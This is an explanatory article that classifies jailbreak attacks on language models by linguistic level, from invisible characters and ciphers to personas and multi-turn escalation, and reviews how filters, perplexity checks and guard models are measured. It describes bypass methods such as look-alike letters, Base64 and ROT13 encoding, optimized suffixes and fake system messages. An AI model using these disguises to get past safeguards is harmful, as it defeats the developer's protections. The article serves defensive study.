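# Matching jailbreak defenses to the linguistic level at which an attack works

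## What is a jailbreak, and what kinds of defense exist?

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a device. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) recounts that chatbot users picked it up on social media, and that for a while it meant the same thing as "prompt injection". Researchers now tend to distinguish between the two. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to turn the system against its user, for example by getting it to leak private data.

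Jailbreaks work at different levels of language, from the spelling of a request to the social situation the user claims to be in. A defense that works against odd spelling may be useless against a false story about the user's situation. Only experiments can show how well each kind of defense works at each level, and these experiments use the same vocabulary and have some of the same measurement problems.

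People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of the model, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A month later, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, reasoning that some unlock only minor misbehavior while others unlock a wide range of harmful output, and that there was no agreed way to describe the difference.

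### How a chat model learns to refuse

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on huge collections of web text, which includes instructions for crimes. Later safety work suppresses that knowledge without removing it, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju point out in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026), so a jailbreak can still reach it.

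Safety training is any change to a model's weights meant to make it refuse harmful requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind they rate as helpful and harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison with written principles, which the model uses to criticize its own drafts.

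The result is a tendency to refuse, with some probability of failing each time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original, undisguised wording. With one answer per request, they counted no harmful answers. When they asked for 100 answers per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

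### Tokens, and why a filter can miss what the model understands

A program called a tokenizer converts text from letters into tokens before the model receives it. Tokens are common words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The usual procedure starts from single bytes and merges pairs that often appear together, in a fixed order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Changing one character changes which merges apply, and therefore which tokens the model receives.

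Suppose a developer forbids its assistant to explain how to bake a lemon cake, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request, and a filter blocks the word "lemon". If someone swaps one letter for a look-alike from another alphabet, people still read "lemon", but the software receives a different character code and different tokens, so a filter that looks for the usual tokens misses the word. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for testing models on altered text, catalogs many such changes, including invisible characters that split words.

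Language models often still interpret text correctly when it is split into unusual tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems, which turns "the" from one token into six. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split unaltered text into tokens at random places. Across 20 benchmarks, three small models kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their normal performance.

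Models can't always read disguised text. In the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score dropped from 95.6% to 57.5%, and to 2.2% with three invisible characters after each visible one. The Llama models they tested could hardly read the text. Both teams found that stronger models generally recover more, so this sort of attack benefits from better models, since a disguise that the model can't read is no use to an attacker.

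Typos can make a detector miss attacks even when it draws on the model's own processing. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. About three ordinary typos per message cut that to 85.4%, although they seldom changed what the message was asking for. This was partly because the probe read only the end of the message, where the typos clustered. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to less than one percentage point.

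### The path of one request

Suppose the lemon-cake request now goes to a deployed assistant with every common safeguard switched on.

Preprocessing defenses act first. They change, sample or statistically screen a request before the model answers. In the layered design of *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the input layer removes stray characters, makes letter case consistent and corrects obvious typos. Other checks screen for known attack patterns and for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. A request that fails a check is blocked.

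The next defense is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts, responses or both as harmful or harmless. Because it is separate, it does not depend on the assistant's own inclination to refuse. The system does not have to refuse everything the guard model labels harmful. Mitchell reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) that Anthropic's system sorts cybersecurity prompts into ones to allow, monitor or block. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics.

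If the request gets through, it reaches the assistant. Safety training has already changed the model's weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually also put a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the user's text, and this can also specify what the model should refuse.

A guard model can then check the answer, either after it is complete or while the model generates it, stopping it midway if necessary. Some systems regenerate the answer until it is acceptable. Checking the output has an advantage over the earlier defenses because a useful cake recipe will normally be in plain words, however strangely the request for it was spelled.

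Defenses at these stages can also work together. In a newer design from Anthropic, a lightweight probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. The two add about 1% to the compute used.

Companies keep the details of their defenses to themselves, and outsiders have had to infer some of them from how long a chatbot takes to respond. This limits what experiments on commercial systems can show, because when a system refuses a request, outside researchers seldom know which layer of defense caused the refusal.

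### Attack success and benign refusals

Researchers usually score a defense by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, that yield a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is better for the defender. Papers are often vague about whether they divide by attempts or by requests.

A system that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a defended system refuses, and an assistant with no safeguards scores perfectly on it. Both rates are therefore needed to judge whether a defense can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

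Developers sometimes deliberately refuse legitimate requests to stop more attacks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A low attack success rate on biology at launch would therefore have been weak evidence that the classifier could tell harmful queries from legitimate ones.

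Good reports give both the success rate of jailbreaks and the refusal rate. Anthropic did this for its 2025 system of input and output classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, no single attack got answers to all eight target queries that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a demanding definition of a successful attack, so some attacks may have partly succeeded.

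### One attempt, or any of N

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 2%, an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding in one attempt, about 18% in ten, and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, in 100. The chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A paper could therefore accurately report a success rate of 2% or 87% against the same defense, depending on how many attempts it allows.

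The formula's result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If a 2% average instead means that two requests in every hundred always work and the other 98 never do, 100 attempts per request still give 2%. Real systems presumably lie somewhere in between, so the formula illustrates the effect of repetition but is a poor way to convert one study's figure into another's.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates for single attempts with success rates for the best of many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted one answer per request for the rival but the best of 392 for its own method. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

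### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Experiments produce thousands of answers, more than people can comfortably read, so software classifies most of them and human labels serve mainly as a reference. The crudest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Other methods use a guard model or similar trained classifier, or give a general-purpose language model grading instructions.

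The choice of scoring method can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model given detailed grading instructions. When the team read the 50 final answers from one of the target models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor harmful.

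*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with the majority vote of three people on the same 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" labels that the people agreed with, and recall is the share of the answers the people found harmful that the judge also labeled harmful. The last column is calculated from these and shows the ASR that each judge's labels would have produced.

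| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier (trained for the task) | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with grading instructions | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with grading instructions | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with grading instructions | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three prompted models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may well do better. But the range is wide enough that two defenses could be equally good even if one paper reports 8% and another reports 53%.

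The trained classifier does fairly well in this table, partly because the 596 answers come from the set its makers built to validate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier and three others on answers produced by attacks, compared the results with 6,642 human labels, and found accuracy close to chance. The test was deliberately hard, since it included only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. Still, these are the answers that jailbreak research most needs to classify correctly.

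Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a judge will mistake a failed attack for a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on mass sampling had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

Using one judge throughout does not fully solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. With a judge that is 80% accurate on each, the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes lower one rate and raise the other. Differences are most trustworthy within a study that uses one judge and checks it against human judgments on each kind of output, while rankings assembled from several papers with different judges deserve very little trust.

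### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack comes from an existing collection, and its author knew nothing about the defense being tested. An adaptive attack targets a known defense, and the attacker revises it after seeing the result of each attempt. Tests on fixed attacks take few resources, are repeatable and suit comparisons between types of attack. But they are a weak guide to how well a defense will work once people know it exists.

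Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The attackers had large computing budgets, so the result is better evidence that these defenses can fail than of how hard they are to break.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for prompt injection, where measuring defenses poses the same problem. It compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defense on a small Qwen3 model. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some of the defenses that scored best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive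 ones.

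## How can jailbreaks be sorted by linguistic level?

Researchers often divide jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes token-level attacks as searches for tokens or strings of tokens that stop a model from refusing, and prompt-level attacks as more natural text written by a person or another language model. The prompt-level group is very broad and includes changes of verb tense, false claims of authority and ten-turn conversations. Papers also disagree about which attacks belong in each group. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) lists the PAIR attack as token-level, even though PAIR uses a language model to write fluent prompts and revise them based on the target's replies.

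Rao and colleagues proposed a finer division in 2023 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in 2024. They thought earlier lists of techniques were often ad hoc, so they based their categories on the levels at which linguists describe language.

### Five levels, with intent kept separate

Suppose a publisher runs an assistant that answers questions about a new detective novel, and has told it never to reveal the ending. A reader can disguise a request for the ending in many ways.

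Orthographic techniques change the script, encoding or spelling of words. The reader might swap some letters for digits and ask about the "3nd1ng", or write the whole question in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Lexical techniques rely on particular words or phrases. The reader could ask for the "denouement", hoping that the safeguards react only to "ending". Rao and colleagues give the example of an optimized suffix, a nonsensical string, found by a computer search, that makes a model more likely to comply with a request when someone adds it to the end.

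Morphosyntactic techniques exploit word forms and sentence structure. The paper's main example is an unfinished sentence, which a model tends to continue even when doing so goes against its instructions. The reader might begin a sentence about what the detective discovers on the last page and leave the assistant to complete it. Asking in the past tense how the story ended would also be a morphosyntactic change.

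Semantic techniques work through the literal meaning of the text. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that meaning matters in many other attacks too, since a model has to understand even an encoded request. They therefore reserve this category for attacks in which meaning plays the most important role. In one type, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In another, the attacker gives it examples with wrong labels, which changes how it interprets its task. The reader could tell the assistant that its job is now to summarize every chapter, including the last.

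Pragmatic techniques depend on what an utterance does in its context, beyond its literal meaning. They include persuasion, pleading and role-play. For example, the reader might ask for the ending openly but claim to be the novel's editor. The real editor could send an identical message, so it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether it is an attack. The personas that users shared in 2022 and 2023 to make ChatGPT act as a character without rules are also pragmatic. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of these prompts, found that most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories.

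Rao and colleagues classify the attacker's intent separately from the linguistic level. An attacker may want to leak information, generate harmful content or make the system perform badly. The reader's intent is the same in every version above, but the false claim to be the editor could also serve another intent, such as getting the assistant to insult the author. Experiments need to separate the effect of intent from that of linguistic level. If every misspelled request in a test is about malware and every role-play request is about insults, a difference in success rates could come from the topic.

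Their definition of a successful jailbreak is also broader than usual, and includes tricking a translation assistant into translating into the wrong language. In tests on models from 2022 and 2023, personas and "safe space" scenarios succeeded most often, followed by orthographic changes, but these results largely measure whether a model abandoned its assigned task. In a sample of outputs that people read, OPT, an open model from Meta, had strayed from its task in 58% of cases but had done what the attacker wanted in only 11%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which levels are most likely to get past a model's refusals.

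### Adding a signal level and a discourse level

The original scheme's five levels leave out two kinds of attack that matter to a defender, so it helps to add a level at each end.

The signal level lies below spelling and covers the physical or encoded form of the input, apart from its words. An attack at this level could insert invisible characters into "ending" or replace its letters with look-alikes. Rao and colleagues define orthographic techniques broadly enough to include these changes, but separating them is useful because they need a different repair. Software can convert look-alike characters with a fixed table, whereas turning "3nd1ng" back into "ending" requires guessing what the writer meant. Speech also needs a signal level, because a recording can be distorted but has no spelling to alter.

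The discourse level lies above pragmatics and covers meaning that builds up across several sentences or turns. The reader could ask who is still a suspect in chapter ten, then who has an alibi in chapter eleven, and continue until one name remains. Each question might be acceptable on its own. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian language model, with about three adversarial messages in each. They argue that labels for harmful content are of limited use in detecting the intermediate steps of such attacks, because the harm may become explicit only at the end.

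Damianakis and Psounis (2026) made the opposite choice in *SoK*, their October survey. Their taxonomy of prompt injections, PIAtlas, labels each turn by itself and treats the order of turns as a matter of delivery. PIAtlas still includes gradual escalation, as a persuasion technique that exploits earlier commitments. But labeling turn by turn could miss the questions about suspects, since none of them needs to contain any persuasion.

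### A rule for choosing the level

Under these definitions, many attacks could plausibly belong to more than one level. A working rule is to assign each attack to the lowest level, on the scale from signal to discourse, at which changing the input would make the model refuse again. The change must keep the underlying request, because deleting the request would undo any attack.

If correcting "3nd1ng" to "ending" makes the assistant refuse, the attack was orthographic. If the assistant still reveals the plot, and refuses only after someone removes the claim to be the editor, the attack was pragmatic and the odd spelling had no effect.

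*Breaking the Assumptions* also classifies attacks by what it would take to disarm them. It defines a "semantic jailbreak" as fluent text that can't be neutralized by removing a short run of tokens. This definition includes role-play and personas, so it spans the semantic and pragmatic levels. Defenders can use this kind of classification to identify what a preprocessing step would have to change. Researchers can test it by making that change, leaving everything else alone, and comparing attack success rates, with enough repeated answers to allow for the randomness of refusals.

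*Say It Differently* (2025) comes close to such a test. It used GPT-4.1 to rewrite requests in a neutral style before they reached the target model. The attack success rate on a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 60.9% to 7.0% on one set of prompts and from 16.7% to 0.6% on another. The paper concludes that style itself drives much of the success. However, the rewriting step also removed manipulative framing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording and grammar from that of pragmatics. A cleaner test would change one level at a time.

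The table applies the rule to common attack families. Most entries are based on how the attack is built, because few experiments have isolated the change in the second column. A dash means Rao and colleagues do not specifically classify that family.

| Attack family | Smallest change likely to undo it | Level by the rule | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted or noisy speech | Clean the recording | Signal | – |
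| Invisible or look-alike characters | Restore the standard character codes | Signal | Orthographic, by their definition |
| Digits for letters, missing vowels, ciphers | Restore the spelling or decode the text | Orthographic | Orthographic |
| Optimized suffix | Alter some of its characters | Orthographic | Lexical |
| Synonyms, slang and euphemisms | Use the plain word | Lexical | – |
| Translation into another language | Translate the request back | Lexical and morphosyntactic | – |
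| Unfinished sentence | Turn it into a complete question | Morphosyntactic | Morphosyntactic |
| Change of tense | Restore the original tense | Morphosyntactic | – |
| Order to ignore instructions or never refuse | Delete the order | Semantic | Semantic |
| Unrelated extra tasks | Delete the extra tasks | Semantic | Lexical |
| A few misleading examples | Correct or delete them | Semantic | Semantic |
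| Persona, fiction, false authority, persuasion | Make the request without the role, story or plea | Pragmatic | Pragmatic |
| Very many examples | Delete most of them | Discourse | – |
| Escalation over several turns | State the whole aim in one message | Discourse | – |

### Hard cases

Optimized suffixes are the clearest case of disagreement. Rao and colleagues call them lexical because they depend on a specific string. But the string contains no words that a person would recognize as a disguise for the request. It is also fragile, and *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that changing 10% of the characters cuts the success rate of such attacks to under 1%. By the rule, these suffixes are orthographic, and in practice they behave more like noise than vocabulary. The term "surface attack" avoids the disagreement because it covers attacks at the signal and orthographic levels, as well as any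 attack carried by an unnatural token string. Other taxonomies also put these suffixes near codes and misspellings. For example, *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, puts them under "Language & Symbol Obfuscation".

Ciphers are easier to sort, because everyone agrees that they are orthographic and decoding the text is enough to undo them. But many cipher attacks also ask for an encoded answer. Decoding the question doesn't remove that request, so the assistant could still write out the novel's ending in a form that a check on its output might not recognize.

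Translation fits the scheme badly, partly because a translated request doesn't need to hide anything. Rao and colleagues mention writing a request in a foreign script, which is orthographic, but a real translation replaces the words and usually the grammar while keeping the meaning, so the rule puts it at both the lexical and morphosyntactic levels. *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025) describes switching between languages as a hybrid of orthographic and semantic manipulation, and *BELLS-O* puts languages with little training data in the same group as encodings. A translated request may succeed simply because safety training included few examples in that language, a problem known as mismatched generalization.

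Poems show why a label needs a precise description of the attack. If a harmful request succeeds in verse but the model refuses the same content in plain prose, the attack worked through wording and sentence structure. If the poem hides the request behind a metaphor, the defender has to interpret the metaphor, and the attack is at least semantic. An attack named "poems" in a well-known 2023 list by Wei and colleagues instead asks the model for unrelated verse as a distraction, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Deleting that extra task would undo the attack, so it is semantic by the rule.

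The linguistic level of an attack that uses examples can depend on how many it contains. A handful of wrongly labeled examples can redefine a task. This attack is semantic because correcting the labels would undo it. Other prompts contain a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers every harmful question. If each exchange matters little by itself and the effect comes from their accumulation, the attack belongs at the discourse level. Finding the boundary between a few examples and many requires experiments on a particular model.

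Fake system messages are harder to sort by linguistic level. The reader could claim in an ordinary sentence to speak for the publisher, or could type formatting that imitates a message from the publisher's software. Both seem pragmatic because they claim the publisher's authority, but a filter can remove or neutralize the fake formatting without understanding the claim. The rule classifies the attack as surface-level if the assistant then refuses, and as pragmatic if the remaining words still persuade it.

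### Sorting an existing list in two ways

The list by Wei and colleagues contains 30 attack methods, which they explained by two ways in which safety training fails. Rao and colleagues re-sorted most of it by linguistic level:

- Orthographic: Base64 and its variants, other ciphers, digits for letters, missing vowels, automatic methods of disguising or splitting a request, and one combined attack.
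- Lexical: distracting extra tasks.
- Morphosyntactic: a demand that the answer begin with a given phrase.
- Semantic: misleading examples, and instructions that rule out the usual forms of refusal.
- Pragmatic: personas without rules, fake developer modes, requests for an encyclopedia article, and other combined attacks.

They put poems and demands for a particular style at both the orthographic and the pragmatic level. Most of the list falls at these two levels, and only four entries fall between them. That may reflect what attackers were trying in 2023, but some placements are debatable. For example, telling a model how to begin its answer is an instruction with a literal meaning, so the rule would make it semantic, but its effect depends on the model's tendency to continue text.

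PIAtlas cuts up the same material differently. Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other part of the text the attacker has changed. This gives six classes:

- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by canceling earlier ones.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, for example with fake system formatting.
- Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect while keeping its meaning.
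- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply.
- Scenario framing changes the role or world in which the model judges the request.
- Output coercion constrains the form of the answer.

Their survey maps every category from Rao and colleagues onto these classes. Orthographic and lexical techniques count as obfuscation. Morphosyntactic techniques count as output coercion, because an unfinished sentence determines how the answer begins. Semantic techniques are split between instruction manipulation and output coercion. Pragmatic techniques fall into four classes: instruction manipulation, social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion. No linguistic category corresponds to structural spoofing, which appears only in some of the example prompts, and fake system messages are similarly hard to place.

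Sorting by linguistic level separates some attacks that other taxonomies group together. PIAtlas counts a synonym, a translation and a cipher as obfuscation, since all of them conceal a request without changing its meaning. Giarrusso and colleagues likewise put rewording in the same family as encoding. The difference matters when choosing a defense, because a program can decode Base64 mechanically, but replacing a euphemism requires working out its meaning. The pragmatic level, however, is broader than the categories in these taxonomies. Rao and colleagues use it for both giving the model a false role and giving it a false reason to comply, which PIAtlas separates. Giarrusso and colleagues divide it further, classifying personas as impersonation, insistent repetition as persuasion, and a request for code that would do the harmful task as a way of overloading the model's attention.

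Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their classes with a type of defense, such as decoding and normalizing text for obfuscation and checking authority outside the prompt for social engineering. They require any new class to have a distinct defense, among other conditions, so attacks and defenses match neatly partly because of how they defined the classes. Experiments still have to show whether each defense works. Some taxonomies classify attacks without regard to how the prompt is constructed. For example, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit.

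### Attacks that use several levels

Rao and colleagues say that they use the linguistic terms "in an analogical fashion" and that their categories do not always match those in linguistics. They also allow one attack to have several labels. One of their examples cancels the earlier instructions (semantic), gives the model a violent persona (pragmatic) and ends with an incomplete sentence (morphosyntactic).

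Combinations like this are common. Giarrusso and colleagues' counts for the seven families of techniques add up to 2,296 across 1,364 conversations, or about 1.7 per conversation. Damianakis and Psounis found a median of two classes per attack among 4,663 templates from existing prompt-injection benchmarks. But nearly all of those templates contained instruction manipulation, so a typical one had only one other class.

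Attackers who face a working defense seem to combine more techniques. The same survey analyzed 4,000 templates from a competition in which people tried to trick a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of them, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates, and social engineering appeared in 67%, compared with 29%. Most submissions failed, so the figures show what attackers tried, not what worked. They also may not hold for jailbreaks, because the templates were prompt injections.

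*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes combined attacks in terms of a core strategy, which carries the harmful request and can work as an attack by itself, and a transformation, such as an encoding, which alters the content. Suppose the reader claims to be the editor and also writes in a cipher. If the assistant is fooled only when both are present, removing either one is enough, and the rule assigns the attack to the orthographic level because decoding is the lower-level repair. If the false claim works equally well in plain text, decoding doesn't stop the attack, and its level is pragmatic. If each works alone, the defender has to undo both, and a single label would be misleading.

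A single label also loses information about attacks in the list by Wei and colleagues. Rao and colleagues count the list's first combined attack as orthographic, but Damianakis and Psounis find four components in it: encoded input, an encoded answer, a required opening and a ban on apologies and disclaimers. Decoding the input would leave the other three. It is therefore better to record every level an attack uses, and to use the rule to find the lowest level at which a defense could stop it. Annotators for PIAtlas follow a similar order, decoding hidden text first because they can't check for a false role or a persuasive argument until they can read the message.

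### Linguistic features and agreement between annotators

The level at which an attack works is different from the linguistic features used to detect it. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Prompter Says*, took a linguistic approach to detecting jailbreaks. According to Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, *Prompter Says* treats sentence structure and phrasing as signs of an attack. Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, list it among systems that classify prompts. A detector like this may identify role-play prompts by their unusually high number of commands, even though the commands are incidental and the attack works through the false role. Removing the commands would then hide the attack from the detector, but the attack would still work.

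People use the word "linguistic" loosely. In the clinical study, it covers four features that are judgments about content and conduct: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behavior and contextual distraction. Using software estimates of these features for messages from medical students, the most accurate classifier found 82% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set of 281 messages, and 75% of the messages it flagged were real attempts. But the study counted unprofessional and off-topic messages as jailbreaks, so these features suited the task. The result gives little guidance on how well they would detect a polite, relevant attack.

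None of these studies measures whether independent annotators would assign the same linguistic level to an attack. Rao and colleagues measured agreement on whether an attack succeeded and report a kappa of 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports kappas between 0.37 and 0.80 for types of cybersecurity harm, with the highest agreement on narrow technical categories such as password cracking.

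PIAtlas has the most detailed test. A language model labeled the attacks, and the first author labeled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the more specific techniques. This suggests that the written definitions are clear enough for a language model to follow. But the first author helped design the taxonomy, and a class that applies to almost every attack makes a high score easier to reach.

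Giarrusso and colleagues got much worse results when they asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful attacks. It identified 22% of the technique families that human annotators had recorded, and 26% when given the taxonomy. Their task was harder, since GPT-5 had to work out which techniques were likely to make the assistant comply in its next answer. Agreement on linguistic levels would probably vary in the same way as agreement on types of harm, because an annotator can find a cipher or an invisible character in the text itself but has to judge why a story worked to classify it as semantic or pragmatic.

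## How does preprocessing stop attacks on spelling and token strings?

Surface attacks leave traces in the text, such as invisible characters or strings of tokens that nobody would write. Preprocessing can restore the text to its standard form, reject text that looks abnormal, or alter the message enough to break the attack while keeping the request readable. Each method relies on a particular property of the attack and fails against attacks that lack it.

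### Converting a message to standard text

Canonicalization works when a fixed rule can reverse the disguise, and almost every kind of disguise needs its own rule. Suppose a reader again asks a publisher's assistant for the ending of a detective novel, and a filter looks for the word "ending".

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several versions of many letters, such as the bold letters used in mathematics. Unicode's compatibility normalization replaces these versions with the ordinary letter. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "е" into a Latin "e", so the software also needs a table of look-alikes. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place, so another rule has to delete them.

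All these rules can damage ordinary text. Normalization turns "x²" into "x2", and replacing look-alike letters garbles Russian. Removing invisible characters damages Persian text and many emoji, which use them. A rule that replaces 3 with "e" and 1 with "i" restores "3nd1ng" to "ending", but it also turns "chapter 13" into "chapter ie".

One solution is to check several versions of the message. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own defense against prompt injection, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. Its rule engine normalizes the text, converts look-alike characters and digits, and decodes seven common encodings, including Base64. It then searches for 93 patterns in four versions of the text: the original, the normalized text, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case. Because CASCADE uses these versions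 only for inspection, a bad conversion can cause a false alarm but can't garble what the assistant receives.

Extra versions also give harmless text more chances to match a pattern. The rule engine flagged 6.05% of the harmless inputs in the audit, but this rate covers all its rules, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came from canonicalization. Such rates depend heavily on the test set. Elsewhere in the audit, putting the same harmless texts into a fixed template cut false alarms from 21.2% to 3.2%.

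Decoding recovers the original text exactly if the software knows the code. ROT13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it a second time restores the text. If the decoded text contains another code, the software has to decode it again. A code it doesn't know goes through unchanged. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested a guard that normalized an agent's outgoing messages before searching them for a secret. The guard had no rule for ROT13, and every message in that code got past it.

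This guard checked output for leaks, but a filter on incoming requests has the same weakness. CASCADE decodes ROT13, so it has closed this gap. But no list can contain every code, because people can invent a new one for a single conversation. The filter has to decode whatever the assistant can, and the range of codes the assistant can decode may grow with every new model.

### Measuring how improbable the text is

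Canonicalization can't turn an optimized suffix back into ordinary words, because the suffix never stood for any. Most defenses against these suffixes target Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG selects tokens for their effect on the model's answer. Its basic form doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix usually looks like gibberish.

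A perplexity filter measures how improbable a message looks to a language model. For a message x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity because a model can often guess the next token, while random tokens have a very high one.

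Suppose a request of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 50, and a suffix adds 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. The perplexity of the whole message is √(50 × 20,000), or 1,000. If the request has 80 tokens, the same suffix raises the perplexity only to about 166, because ordinary text makes up more of the average.

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. After they excluded prompts that still contained GCG's starting string, all the rest were above 200.

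They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some of these had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 on GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject the misspelled sentence.

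Length helps separate suffix attacks from ordinary prompts, because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together, and it caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had the perplexity of ordinary text.

Another way to avoid dilution is to score the message in short pieces. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a filter on the whole message with one that checked windows of ten tokens. They set the thresholds just high enough to let through every undisguised harmful request in their collection, so that the filters would react only to the suffix. On each of five models, at most 1% of the attacks passed either filter. The whole-message filter also flagged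 6% of harmless prompts on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to refuse outright and suggested passing flagged messages to other defenses. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further by scoring individual tokens alongside their neighbors, which can show where the abnormal text is.

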